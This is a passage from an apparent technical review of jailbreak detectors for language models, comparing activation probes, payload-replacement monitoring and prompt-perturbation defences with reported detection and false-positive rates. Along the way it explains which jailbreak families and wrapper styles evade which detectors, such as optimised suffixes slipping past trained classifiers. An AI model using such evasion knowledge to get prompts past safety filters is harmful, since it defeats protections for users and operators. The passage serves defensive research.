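The first stage selects a layer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each producing new activations. Lin and colleagues compared the activations for harmless prompts, harmful prompts and jailbreaks at every layer. The differences were largest at the third and fourth layers, so Alert uses the activations from the fourth. Because this layer comes early in the stack, Alert can stop a prompt before the model finishes processing it.

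The second stage selects a module within that layer. Many models compute two sets of numbers there and multiply them:

*h* = *c* ⊙ *g*,

where *c* are the context features, *g* are the gating features and ⊙ means that each number in one is multiplied by its counterpart in the other. If a number in *c* is 4 and its counterpart in *g* is 0.1, the product is only 0.4, so a strong signal in *c* nearly disappears. To find out whether this happens to signals about safety, the researchers calculated for each position *i* in these lists

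RD(*i*, *p*) = |mean*ₚ*(*i*) − mean_harmful(*i*)| / sd_harmful(*i*),

which is the distance between prompts of type *p* and plain harmful prompts, in standard deviations. Suppose that at one position harmful prompts average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, jailbreaks average 5.3 and harmless prompts average 7. The RD is 0.3 for jailbreaks and 2 for harmless prompts, so a classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts at this position should also catch the jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues found many such positions in *c* and *g*, but the difference mostly vanished in the hidden states, the layer's combined output that most probes use. Alert therefore reads *c* and *g* separately.

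The third stage gives some tokens more weight than others. Alert computes the average features of harmless training prompts and of harmful ones, then measures how far each token in a new prompt is from these averages. For each average, a token at distance *dᵢ* gets the weight

*αᵢ* = exp(−*dᵢ*) / Σ exp(−*dⱼ*),

and Alert uses the mean of the two weights. If a prompt had only two tokens, at distances 1 and 3, they would get weights of 88% and 12%. Two small classifiers, one for *c* and one for *g*, then score the weighted features, and Alert averages their scores. Both compress the features before classifying them, which discourages them from relying on accidental details of the training prompts.

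Lin and colleagues tested Alert on three open models with three kinds of jailbreak. AutoDAN and Adaptive Attack are optimised methods, and CodeChameleon disguises the request as a programming task. The harmful requests came from three public benchmarks, and each test set contained about as many harmless prompts as jailbreaks.

| Model | Alert's average accuracy | Next-best detector's average accuracy |
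|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| Mistral (7B) | 94.4% | 55.6% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 90.0% | 79.5% |

The choice of module made the biggest difference. On AutoDAN prompts for Llama 3, selecting only the layer gave 49% accuracy, no better than guessing. Reading *c* and *g* separately raised it to 94%, and weighting the tokens raised it to 98%. The weakest result was 68%, on one set of AutoDAN prompts for Vicuna.

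Lin and colleagues did not train the classifiers on AutoDAN prompts, but they used these prompts to choose the layer, so the results on Adaptive Attack and CodeChameleon are better evidence of transfer. None of the three methods is a hand-written wrapper of the kind users share on forums.

Accuracy on a balanced test set is also a poor measure of false positives. Alert's accuracy and F1 scores on Llama 3 suggest that it caught at least 95% of the jailbreaks, but flagged 1% to 2% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, 8% in another and about 10% in the third. These rates are far above 0.1%, although the harmless prompts were unusually difficult. GPT-5 wrote them by keeping the sentence structure of the harmful requests and replacing the aim with an innocent one.

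Matching the sentences in this way avoids a known problem, in which probes learn the phrasing of requests instead of their harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on plain harmful requests and ordinary harmless instructions, then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent, as in "How to make a bread". The probes had been at least 98% accurate on the originals, but classified only 8% to 37% of the innocent versions correctly. When the researchers also rephrased the innocent versions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had mostly learned how people phrase harmful requests in these datasets.

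Alert's token weights also make it rely mainly on the request, unlike the other detectors. When Lin and colleagues separated jailbreaks by hand, the tokens in the wrappers were farther from the averages than those in the requests, so Alert gives the wrapper less weight. This makes it closer to a request classifier that can cope with wrappers. If it works as intended, it should flag an openly harmful request and let the wrapped bread question through. The results don't show whether it does, because the harmless test prompts had no wrappers.

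### An independent test of similar detectors

Nobody has published an independent test of Alert, but there is one of MTK, a detector with a similar aim. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes how MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of plain harmless and harmful prompts, without using example jailbreaks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested MTK and three other detectors that read a model's internal signals. The study used 12 jailbreak families on four open models and set the detectors' thresholds with prompts from real users.

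At a false positive rate of about 1%, MTK's average detection rate was between 12.5% and 36.9%, depending on the model. The best result from any of the four detectors was 41.6%, from a simple linear probe on Llama 3. On that model, MTK had an average AUC of 0.962 but caught only 17.4% of the jailbreaks at the 1% false positive rate. A detector can score most jailbreaks above most harmless prompts and still miss many of them when the threshold is high enough to let nearly all harmless prompts through.

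One family, SAA, combines a fixed template with an optimised string at the end. On Llama 3, with a false positive rate of about 5%, MTK caught 0.7% of 850 SAA prompts with different requests. It caught 96.9% when Tehabsim and colleagues removed the strings and left everything else in place.

Adding examples of a missed family can fix the gap, but it can also make the detector worse at catching other families. On Llama 3, replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average for the other 11 families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA and reduced the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who adds a new wrapper to a detector like this therefore has to retest the detector on the old ones.

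### A vendor's detector with private examples

Companies that receive jailbreak reports can train on wrappers that are not public. 0DIN, which runs the bug-bounty programme mentioned earlier, used 3,426 reported attacks to train SusFactor, a classifier that scores how likely a prompt is to be malicious. The rest of its 68,935 training examples came from public datasets, and 72% of the total were harmless. On 338 successful jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public test set, SusFactor missed 12.1%, compared with 23.7% for Meta's newer Prompt Guard 2. It also flagged 9% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4% for Prompt Guard 2, so part of its lower miss rate comes from flagging more prompts overall. The two detectors' AUCs, 0.954 and 0.946, were too close to rank them.

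0DIN also trained a version without the reported attacks. That version missed 77.5% of the jailbreaks, and its AUC fell to 0.733, so the threshold alone can't explain the difference. Detection fell most for jailbreaks that end in an optimised string. The reduced version missed 85% to 96% of these, depending on the attack (86% for GCG), compared with 32% of prompts from PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request until another complies. PAIR-style prompts are more common in public data.

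According to 0DIN, the full version detects intent rather than surface technique, because its miss rates are similar across methods. The reduced version's results are evidence against this, because a detector of intent shouldn't miss most GCG prompts after a few thousand examples, some with GCG-style strings, are removed from its training data. 0DIN checked that the training data and the test shared no text, but they did share techniques.

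These are 0DIN's own results, and outsiders can't repeat the training because the reported attacks are private. 0DIN acknowledges that if 1% of prompts are attacks, only about 9% of the prompts SusFactor flags at its default threshold will be real attacks. It recommends adjusting the threshold for each customer and retraining every month or quarter.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

In these tests, "unseen" could mean a new payload in a familiar wrapper, a new wording of a familiar technique, or a new kind of wrapper. The rates below come from different test sets and thresholds, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

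| Test | What was new to the detector | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Detector, retrained weekly | Mostly the payload, sometimes the wording | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| SusFactor | Mostly the wording | 88% | 9% |
| BERT with one type left out | A type of hand-written wrapper, with related types still in training | 92–100% | Not comparable |
| SusFactor without reported attacks, on optimised strings | The kind of wrapper, in many cases | 4–15% | 1% |
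| Continuous Detector on AutoDAN and GCG | The kind of wrapper | 10% and 14% of harmful cases | Not comparable |
| MTK | Every kind of wrapper | 12.5–36.9% | About 1% |
| Alert on Llama 3 | Every kind of wrapper, though AutoDAN guided the design | At least 95% | About 1–10% |

Trained detectors work well on new payloads and usually on new wording. They can also catch a new type of hand-written wrapper if it describes the chatbot and its rules in terms similar to those of older wrappers. The Continuous Detector and the reduced version of SusFactor caught only about 4% to 15% of optimised strings unlike most of their training data. Alert did much better on optimised jailbreaks, but it has much higher false positive rates than the Continuous Detector and relies largely on the request rather than the wrapper.

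## Can a wrapper be recognised by its effect on a model?

Trained detectors tend to miss wrappers that look unlike their training examples. But all working universal jailbreaks make the model answer harmful requests, however different they look. A defender can test for this effect by putting known harmful requests into a suspected wrapper and running the result on a model. The defender can also make small changes to the prompt and check whether the model starts to refuse.

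### Replacing the payload

Piet and colleagues designed a test of the first kind, Active Monitoring, to complement the Continuous Detector, the classifier they retrained every week. It needs no labelled prompts and no training, and it works in five steps:

1. A content filter, OpenAI's Moderation API, checks the chatbot's answer to each prompt. The system keeps the prompt only if the filter flags the answer as harmful.
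2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the prompt into its parts. It copies out the payload and writes a version of the prompt with a placeholder in the payload's place.
3. The system replaces the placeholder with each of ten test requests in turn and runs the results on Mistral 7B, a small open model.
4. The content filter checks the ten answers and assigns each harmful one to a category, such as violence or self-harm.
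5. The system counts the distinct categories and flags the original prompt if there are five or more.

The ten test requests each ask for a different kind of harm. Piet and colleagues chose ones that Mistral and another small model, Vicuna, refused when asked plainly but answered inside well-known wrappers. If Mistral answers one of them, the wrapper is therefore the likely reason. For an extracted wrapper *e*, test requests *q*₁ to *q*₁₀ and a test model *M*,

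score(*e*) = number of distinct harm categories among *M*(*e* || *q*₁), …, *M*(*e* || *q*₁₀).

Here is how the score works out in three cases:

| Extracted text | What the test model does | Harmful answers | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak | Answers eight test requests and refuses two | 8 | 8 | Flagged |
| A prompt that works for one request only | Ignores the test requests and answers the original request ten times | 10 | 1 | Not flagged |
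| A template that the model refuses | Refuses all ten | 0 | 0 | Not flagged |

The middle row is the reason for counting categories instead of harmful answers. A long story written for one purpose can keep producing the same harmful answer whatever replaces the placeholder, so counting harmful answers would give it the highest possible score.

With only ten requests, chance affects the score of a moderately strong wrapper. If the tests are independent, a wrapper that works on 70% of requests scores five or more about 95% of the time. The figure is 62% for a wrapper that works on half of requests and 15% for one that works on 30%.

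### Results on familiar and unfamiliar wrappers

At a false positive rate of 1%, Active Monitoring detected 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. These rates imply that about 15% of attempts produced no answer that the filter flagged, so the system did not test them. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the miss rate for the first group, 4.1%, as the true positive rate.

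| Jailbreaks | Active Monitoring, those with harmful output | Active Monitoring, all attempts | Continuous Detector, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset | 95.9% | 81.5% | 99.8% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| GCG | 79% | 59% | 12% |

The Continuous Detector performed better on the main dataset, but Active Monitoring caught four to five times as many of the AutoDAN and GCG prompts. Its performance also stayed constant over the ten months of data without retraining.

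The two systems miss different prompts. Of the jailbreaks that the Continuous Detector missed, 57% produced harmful output, and Active Monitoring caught three quarters of those. Flagging a prompt when either system flagged it raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. The gain is small because the main dataset contains few unfamiliar wrappers. Piet and colleagues suggest using Active Monitoring to bring new wrappers to human analysts, who can add them to the Continuous Detector's training data.

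Some of the apparent misses are arguably correct. One prompt in the dataset began with a fiction-writing task and then asked an unrelated harmful question. It counted as a jailbreak, but that opening did not work with other payloads, so Active Monitoring was right not to classify it as universal.

### How much the test depends on the original request

By the third step, the test requests have replaced the original payload, so it no longer matters. RePD also separates the payload from the wrapper, but it then evaluates the payload, whereas Active Monitoring evaluates the wrapper.

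The first step does depend on the payload. If someone asks the bread question inside a powerful universal jailbreak, the chatbot gives a recipe, the content filter finds nothing harmful and the system never examines the wrapper. This spares an innocent user, but the system also misses the wrapper when the payload is harmful in a way the filter does not recognise.

Piet and colleagues argue that this matters little for a popular wrapper, since someone will soon use it with a payload the filter catches. If one use in five draws a flagged answer, the chance that ten independent uses all go unflagged is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For thirty uses, it is about 0.1%. The argument is weaker for a private wrapper that one person uses for a single kind of request.

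Once the system flags a prompt, the company also has a copy of the wrapper without its payload, which it could store as a signature.

The filter in the first step saves computation. When Piet and colleagues ran the WildChat prompts through Mistral, the filter flagged the answers to about 6% of them. At that rate, a service with a million prompts a day would have to separate about 60,000 of them and run the test model 600,000 times. Without the filter, it would need a million separations and ten million runs. A chatbot with better refusal training than Mistral should produce fewer harmful answers, leaving fewer prompts to test.

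### Errors in separating the payload

Piet and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on known wrappers combined with harmful requests, and it separated wrapper from payload correctly in 95% of cases. The larger GPT-4o was correct in 98%, but was slower and more expensive. When GPT-4o-mini failed, it either refused the task or missed part of the payload. Even a partial separation often left a template that worked.

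Nonsensical text is harder to separate. Piet and colleagues attribute the remaining misses on AutoDAN and GCG to the separation step, because the model failed to identify where the string began and ended. Their 95% figure therefore applies to readable wrappers with a distinct payload.

Separation can also make an innocent instruction look like a wrapper. In one false positive, a user asked the chatbot to shorten a sentence from a social media profile, and the content filter wrongly flagged the answer. GPT-4o-mini then extracted "Make this sentence shorter" and part of the next word as the template. Mistral must have given harmful answers to at least five test requests placed in this template, although it had refused the same requests when asked plainly. Other false positives were openly harmful requests that had no wrapper but that Mistral had answered. Both kinds of error would probably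 be rarer with a test model that refused more reliably.

### Choosing the test model

A wrapper can work on the deployed model but fail on the test model, or the reverse. Some wrappers in the dataset were so long that they nearly filled Mistral's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Mistral then produced little or no text, which the system counted as harmless. An encoding that only the deployed model can decode would also score zero.

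Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when jailbreaks that work on one model also work on another. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and sampled ten answers to each. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether harmless prompts with similar representations in one model also had similar representations in the other. The more similar the models, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. A company would therefore do best to test wrappers on the deployed model itself or on a smaller model from the same family.

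However, even very small models may be informative. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, had models with at most a billion parameters draft several answers to each prompt, then gave the prompt and drafts to the filter Llama Guard 2. For GCG and AutoDAN, this reduced the filter's miss rate by an average of 32.4% compared with the prompt alone, though results varied a lot (standard deviation about 33%). Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%, and checking drafts took 97% less time than waiting for an answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. This safeguard judges whether the answers are harmful, so it is a request classifier, but its drafts could also help choose which prompts to send for payload replacement.

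The test model should also have the same standing instructions as the deployed one. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested ordinary role prompts from a public collection, such as those asking a model to act as a translator or a maths teacher. A philosophy tutor role increased the success of jailbreaks by 50 percentage points, while a performance engineer role reduced it by 10. A wrapper that scores three on a model without instructions could therefore score well above five on the same model in a tutoring app.

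### Disturbing the prompt

The second approach makes small changes to the whole prompt, so it doesn't need to separate out the payload. It assumes that these changes will disable a jailbreak but leave a harmless prompt working. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) developed an early version, *SmoothLLM*, after finding that GCG strings stop working if a few of their characters change. SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of a prompt, replaces a share of the characters in each, chosen at random, and runs the model on every copy. It then classifies each answer as harmful or harmless and returns one from the majority.

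If each altered copy fails as a jailbreak with probability *α*, the chance that the vote blocks the attack is

*P* = Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α*ᵗ (1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies, an *α* of 70% gives a 95% chance of blocking the attack, but an *α* of 40% gives only 37%. Voting therefore helps a lot against fragile wrappers and can make matters worse with sturdy ones.

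Consistent with this, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. It only halved the success rate of PAIR's fluent prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it 29-fold on GPT-3.5. The method requires *N* times as many model runs, and altering the text can also worsen answers to harmless questions. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

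Robey and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed level of protection, assuming that a string always fails once *k* of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds. In their experiments, success faded gradually. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 × exp(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

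This gives about 30% with no characters changed and 4% with six. It never falls below 1.3%, however many characters change. PAIR prompts needed more changes for the same reduction.

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes eight altered copies of a prompt and compares the model's answers with each other, instead of voting on whether they are harmful. A jailbreak may get a refusal for some copies and a full answer for others, while a harmless question should get similar answers each time. JailGuard converts the answers to vectors and flags the prompt if they differ by more than a threshold. One version alters the three sentences with the most important words five times as heavily, which worked particularly well on long role-play templates.

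The text experiments used 6,000 harmless questions and 4,000 attacks that had succeeded on GPT-3.5, including prompt injections and jailbreaks from more than 50 human-written templates. JailGuard caught 86% of the attacks, compared with 41% to 45% for versions of SmoothLLM. But judging from its precision, it also flagged about 14% of the harmless questions, more than twice the rate for SmoothLLM's best version. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold using 70% of the same data, so results on new prompts could be worse. Requests for poems or stories may be a particular problem, since a model can give very different answers to them without any attack.

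### Searching for a refusal

*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, which keeps disturbing the prompt until the model refuses or a set number of tries runs out. Lin, Niu and colleagues argue that attackers usually start from a request the model refuses and revise it many times until it works. If so, the model should still refuse most nearby prompts, and a small disturbance should be enough to trigger a refusal.

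Changing a word can alter a sentence's meaning a little or a lot, so Lin and colleagues add noise to the model's embeddings of the prompt's tokens. They first tried many strengths and positions. Weak noise often changed nothing, and very strong noise produced gibberish. At strengths in between, refusals and normal answers alternated without a clear pattern, so no single strength worked for every prompt. Noise in the last token, which reflects everything before it, was the most effective. Adding noise to the words that set up a fictional scene worked slightly better than adding it to the most harmful words, which is weak evidence that the test responds to the wrapper as well as the payload.

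The search first tries four steps towards each of a few particular tokens, because most of the successful noise had moved an embedding towards one of them. If the model still has not refused, the system tries random strengths and narrows the range whenever the model produces gibberish. The system flags the prompt as soon as the model refuses.

Lin and colleagues tested this on successful jailbreaks from five automated methods:

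| Model | GCG | PAIR | Random search | I-FSJ | AutoDAN-Turbo | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 99% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 65% | 0–1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 1–2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 87% | 98% | 99% | 52% | 0% |

The random search method changes a few tokens in a string at the end of the prompt, I-FSJ adds worked examples, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several strategies and adapts them to the target. The 100% detection rate for PAIR on Llama 2 means little because the paper also reports a 0% success rate for PAIR on that model, so there were few if any successful prompts to detect.

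AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against Vicuna 75% of the time without a defence, 52% with SmoothLLM and 26% with the new method. The new method left Vicuna's score on an instruction-following test at 47%, whereas SmoothLLM reduced it to 24%. When the attacks could adapt to the defence, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rose by one to seven percentage points, depending on the model.

Lin and colleagues measured false positive rates on ordinary instructions from two standard test sets. They did not test harmless questions on sensitive subjects or harmless questions inside wrappers. The rate depends on how long the search runs, because every try is another chance for a refusal. If noise made the model refuse a harmless prompt once in a thousand tries, a search of 50 tries would flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

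Most of the extra computation also goes to harmless prompts. The search ends early for a typical jailbreak, but it must use every try before it can clear a harmless prompt. The detection rate reached about 90% with 50 tries, so a service that checked all its traffic this way would run the model up to 50 extra times for nearly every prompt. Like Active Monitoring, the method is more practical for prompts that another check has already flagged as suspicious.

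Adding noise to embeddings requires access to the model's internals. When that access isn't available, Lin and colleagues find noise that works on an open model, convert the altered embeddings back into words, and send the reworded prompts to the target. With many rewordings, this method caught 56% to 71% of jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and 76% to 83% on Gemini 2.5, depending on the attack. With one rewording, it caught no more than a third. They do not report false positive rates for this version.

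It is unclear how well these results apply to wrappers that people share. All five attacks in the test are automated, and the argument for fragility assumes that someone revised the prompt until it only just worked. Widely shared wrappers keep working when the payload changes and, as Shen and colleagues found, often when the wrapper is reworded, so the most reusable ones may be the hardest to disrupt. JailGuard's test included human-written templates, but mostly mixed with other attacks.

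Disturbance also relies on the request more than payload replacement does. Disrupting the wrapper brings back a refusal only if the model recognises the payload as something to refuse. If the developer never trained the model to refuse a certain kind of fraud, adding noise will not reveal a wrapper around a request for that fraud. Payload replacement could still detect the wrapper if the content filter flagged the first answer, because it tests the wrapper with requests the model normally refuses. The wrapped bread question should usually pass a disturbance test because the model has no reason to refuse it, unless the model refuses the wrapper itself, as Llama 3.1 usually did with announced encodings.

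*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the prompt's text for fragility instead of the model's answer. One model reduces the prompt to a structured outline, another rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and a third checks what is missing. A plain question should survive this, but a request scattered across pieces of code may lose the connections between them. Because some wrappers are coherent enough to survive too, a separate check judges whether the original prompt is harmful. The combined system reduced the success rate of CodeAttack, which hides requests in programming tasks, from 15.2% to 0.1%, and of a broader set of jailbreaks from 29.3% to 10%. It flagged about 2% of harmless prompts in each of two test sets. These rates do not separate the effect of the rebuilding test from that of the harmfulness check.

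## What can be detected when the wrapper rewrites the request?

A reshaping wrapper turns the request into a scene, a plot or a professional task. This leaves no text that stays the same across payloads for a signature to match, and no separate payload to cut out and replace. A detector therefore has to recognise a way of asking instead of a piece of text. Researchers have mostly looked for that way of asking in a model's activations.

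### One request in three framings

Suppose someone wants to know how to bake a white loaf. Inside a slot wrapper, that question would appear word for word. These three prompts reshape it instead:

| Framing | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Scene in a novel | Write the scene where a baker's widow, alone in the shop before dawn, makes her husband's white loaf from memory. Let the reader follow her hands at every step. |
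| Professional task | You train kitchen staff at a small hotel. Draft the manual page that a new cook will need on the morning the bread delivery fails. |
| Radio dialogue | Two old friends argue on the radio about why one's bread always comes out flat. Give the quantities and times each of them swears by. |

A good answer to any of these prompts would explain how to make bread. But no three-word sequence appears in more than one of them, so a near-duplicate comparison gives every pair a score of zero. A comparison of meaning might link them, but mainly because they all concern bread, which is the payload. A defender looking for the wrapper would want to match the widow's scene with other scenes, whatever their characters are making.

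Removing the payload doesn't work either. To turn the widow's scene into a request about bicycle tyres, a user would have to change the shop, the hour and the husband's loaf. Only the plan would stay the same, with a character doing a job slowly enough for the reader to learn it. The model that separated 95% of readable slot wrappers for Piet and colleagues would fail here because the scene contains no question to copy out.

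### What the framing model implies for a detector

Farzam and colleagues model a framing as a set of weights on a task's rewards and penalties, with a threshold for complying. Changing the framing can therefore change the answer to the same task, much as people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality".

A plain request gives every consideration a weight of 1. Writing **1** for that list of equal weights, a framing turns a refusal into an answer when

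**1** · (*r* − *b*) ≤ *U* < *ω*(*F*) · (*r* − *b*).

In the earlier example, the framing halved the weight on risk, which lifted a harmful request's total above the threshold of zero. It changes the weights in the same way for the bread question, but that question scores +3 for usefulness and 0 for risk, so its total is 3 with or without the framing. If the model is right, a detector that uses only *F* can identify an attempt to shift the weights and should flag both prompts, but it can't determine whether the attempt changed the outcome.

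To build such a detector, Farzam and colleagues train a small network to split a language model's activations into two vectors, *v_g* for the goal and *v_f* for the framing. They measure the overlap between them as

Δ = average of (*v_g* · *v_f*)²,

which is zero if the two vectors are always at right angles. They try to keep Δ small, but they don't aim for zero.

Their main reason is that not every goal fits every framing, so a fluent prompt's framing gives some information about its goal. They argue that if neither vector contained information about the other, one could combine any goal with any framing and still get a sensible prompt. They also warn that forcing Δ down can make each vector describe its own factor less well and remove information about how goal and framing interact.

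The warning is reasonable, but the argument from fluency does not quite establish that Δ has to be positive, because two vectors can be at right angles even when each can be worked out exactly from the other. For example, if the only possible pairs are *v_g* = (1, 0) with *v_f* = (0, 1), and *v_g* = (−1, 0) with *v_f* = (0, −1), then *v_g* · *v_f* is always zero. So a low Δ would not show that the framing vector contains no information about the goal either.

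### GoalFrameBench

Training the network requires pairs of prompts that share one factor and differ in the other. Farzam and colleagues built a collection of such pairs, GoalFrameBench, from existing prompts. The harmful prompts were jailbreaks made with PAIR, an automated rewriting method, and the harmless ones came from JailbreakBench.

GPT-4.1 then produced variations that either kept the framing and rewrote the prompt around a different goal, or kept the goal and invented a new scenario. Together with the originals, these made 5,286 prompts. Adding each goal as a plain request, which counts as having no framing, brought the total to 6,269. The researchers obtained 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 pairs with the same framing from these prompts.

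One harmless goal in the collection is to get advice on protecting one's own work from piracy. In one version, the user is a consultant on a film about a character who is trying to do this. In another, the user needs a realistic forum post as a prop for a documentary drama.

It is harder to keep a framing fixed while the goal changes. Two of the published examples share a framing, in which a novelist wants a realistic chapter. The book is a workplace drama when the goal is advice on avoiding drunk driving, but a psychological thriller with different characters and a different plot when the goal is an account of how certain cults indoctrinated people. The rewriting also changed the second goal from a factual question to a request for step-by-step manipulation techniques, which many reviewers would no longer call harmless.

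### How ReDAct separates the two factors

The network is called ReDAct. It reads the activations at one layer of a language model, whose own settings stay fixed, and has two small branches that output *v_g* and *v_f*. Training minimises

loss = contrastive term + *λ*₁ × overlap term + *λ*₂ × reconstruction term,

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much the last two terms count.

The contrastive term pulls together the vectors of prompts that share a factor and pushes apart those that don't. For the goal vector, it is the average of

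−log [ exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) / (exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) + Σ exp(*sⱼ*/*τ*)) ],

where *s*⁺ is the dot product of the goal vectors of two prompts with the same goal, each *sⱼ* is the dot product with a prompt that has a different goal, and *τ* controls how sharply the term distinguishes between them. Suppose *τ* is 0.5 and there are two prompts with other goals. If the matching prompt scores 0.8 and the others score 0.2 and 0, the term is about 0.41. If the matching prompt scores 0.2 and one of the others scores 0.8, it rises to about 1.61. A second copy of the term does the same for framing vectors.

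The overlap term is Δ, measured on each batch of prompts. The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the original activations and a version that another small network rebuilds from *v_g* and *v_f*. The reconstruction term prevents ReDAct from discarding information that neither contrastive term uses. Farzam and colleagues also add gradient reversal, which makes it harder to predict one factor from the other factor's vector. For a seven-billion-parameter model, training takes a few hours on a single GPU.

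The paper proves that, with unlimited data and *τ* close to zero, the best possible *v_f* completely identifies the framing and the best possible *v_g* completely identifies the goal. The proof does not rule out that *v_f* also contains information about the goal, so how well the two are separated has to be tested experimentally.

### FrameShield's anomaly score

FrameShield, the detector itself, looks for framing vectors that would be unusual for harmless prompts. It works in four steps:

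1. It computes *v_f* for about 1,200 harmless prompts from GoalFrameBench and finds their average and the main directions in which they vary.
2. It rescales a new prompt's vector so that each direction is measured in standard deviations from the average. The result is *z*.
3. It discards the directions that account for the top 80% of the variation among harmless prompts.
4. It adds up the squares of what remains, *s*(*x*) = ‖*z* − *PPᵀz*‖², where *PPᵀz* is the discarded part, and flags the prompt if *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold.

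Suppose there are three directions, and the score leaves out the first because it accounts for 80% of the variation. A prompt at (4, 0.5, 1) scores 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, despite its unusual first value. A prompt at (1, 0.5, 3) scores 0.5² + 3² = 9.25. Harmless framings can differ a lot along the discarded direction, so the score uses only the directions along which they seldom differ.

If harmless vectors follow a normal distribution, these scores follow a chi-squared distribution, and Farzam and colleagues set the threshold at its 95th percentile. In the example, the threshold is 5.99, so FrameShield flags only the prompt that scores 9.25. This threshold gives a false positive rate of about 5%, which would be far too high for everyday traffic.

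FrameShield has two versions. FrameShield-Last reads the model's final layer and needs no harmful prompts to set up its score, although ReDAct's training uses them. FrameShield-Crit uses known harmful and harmless prompts to choose its layer. It tries each layer in the second half of the model and picks the one where the two groups' scores are farthest apart.

### JBShield's two concepts

The main comparison in the tests is with *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier detector that also reads activations. It distinguishes two directions in the activations, a "toxic concept" that represents harmful content and a "jailbreak concept" that represents whatever makes the model comply. To find the toxic concept, *JBShield* pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtracts one set of activations from the other and takes the direction that best summarises the differences.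 For the jailbreak concept, it compares jailbreaks with plain harmful prompts.

Let *e*(*x*) be the activations at the last token of a new prompt. JBShield computes

*s_t* = cos(*e*(*x*) − average harmless prompt, toxic direction)

*s_j* = cos(*e*(*x*) − average harmful prompt, jailbreak direction)

and flags the prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. The two scores can come from different layers. As a simplified example, put the average harmless prompt at (0, 0) and the average harmful prompt at (1, 0), and let the toxic direction be (1, 0) and the jailbreak direction (0, 1). A jailbreak at (1, 1) has a toxic score of 0.71 and a jailbreak score of 1. The bread question in the same wrapper might be at (0, 1). Its jailbreak score is still 0.71, but its toxic score is 0, so it passes.

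JBShield therefore combines a wrapper detector with a request classifier. The directions are also partly readable by people. In Mistral 7B, the vocabulary words nearest to the toxic direction for plain harmful prompts included "caution" and "warning". Those nearest to the jailbreak direction included "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN, whose prompts set up a role-play, and "decode" for Base64.

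JBShield averaged 95% accuracy across nine kinds of jailbreak and five open models when calibrated separately for each kind, using 30 examples each of harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts. On Mistral, accuracy was usually above 84% even when JBShield was calibrated on one kind of jailbreak and tested on another. One exception was Puzzler, which hints at a request instead of stating it. JBShield's F1 score on Puzzler fell below 0.2 when it was calibrated on other jailbreaks.

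Zhang and colleagues also tested whether JBShield flags harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper. They took 850 AutoDAN prompts and replaced the harmful content with something innocent. JBShield correctly passed 91% to 97% of these on three of the models, but only 19% on Mistral and on Vicuna 13B. It therefore flagged about four in five harmless prompts on those two models, though Zhang and colleagues call this a slight decline. Something in the wrapper activated the toxic concept, so JBShield had not separated that concept from the jailbreak concept on those models.

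The paper's comparison of JBShield with older detectors is hard to interpret because, for most of the older ones, "accuracy" seems to mean the detection rate. Their accuracies and F1 scores are consistent only under that reading. Perspective API, a toxicity filter, is listed at 0% accuracy against most of the jailbreaks, although a detector that flagged nothing would be 50% accurate on a test with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Llama Guard's average of 62% would be an accuracy of about 81% if it flagged no harmless prompts, which is much closer to JBShield's 95%.

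Zhang and colleagues reported that attacks adapted to JBShield succeeded at most 4% of the time on average, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found the defence vulnerable to attacks designed with the detector in mind.

### Results on eight models

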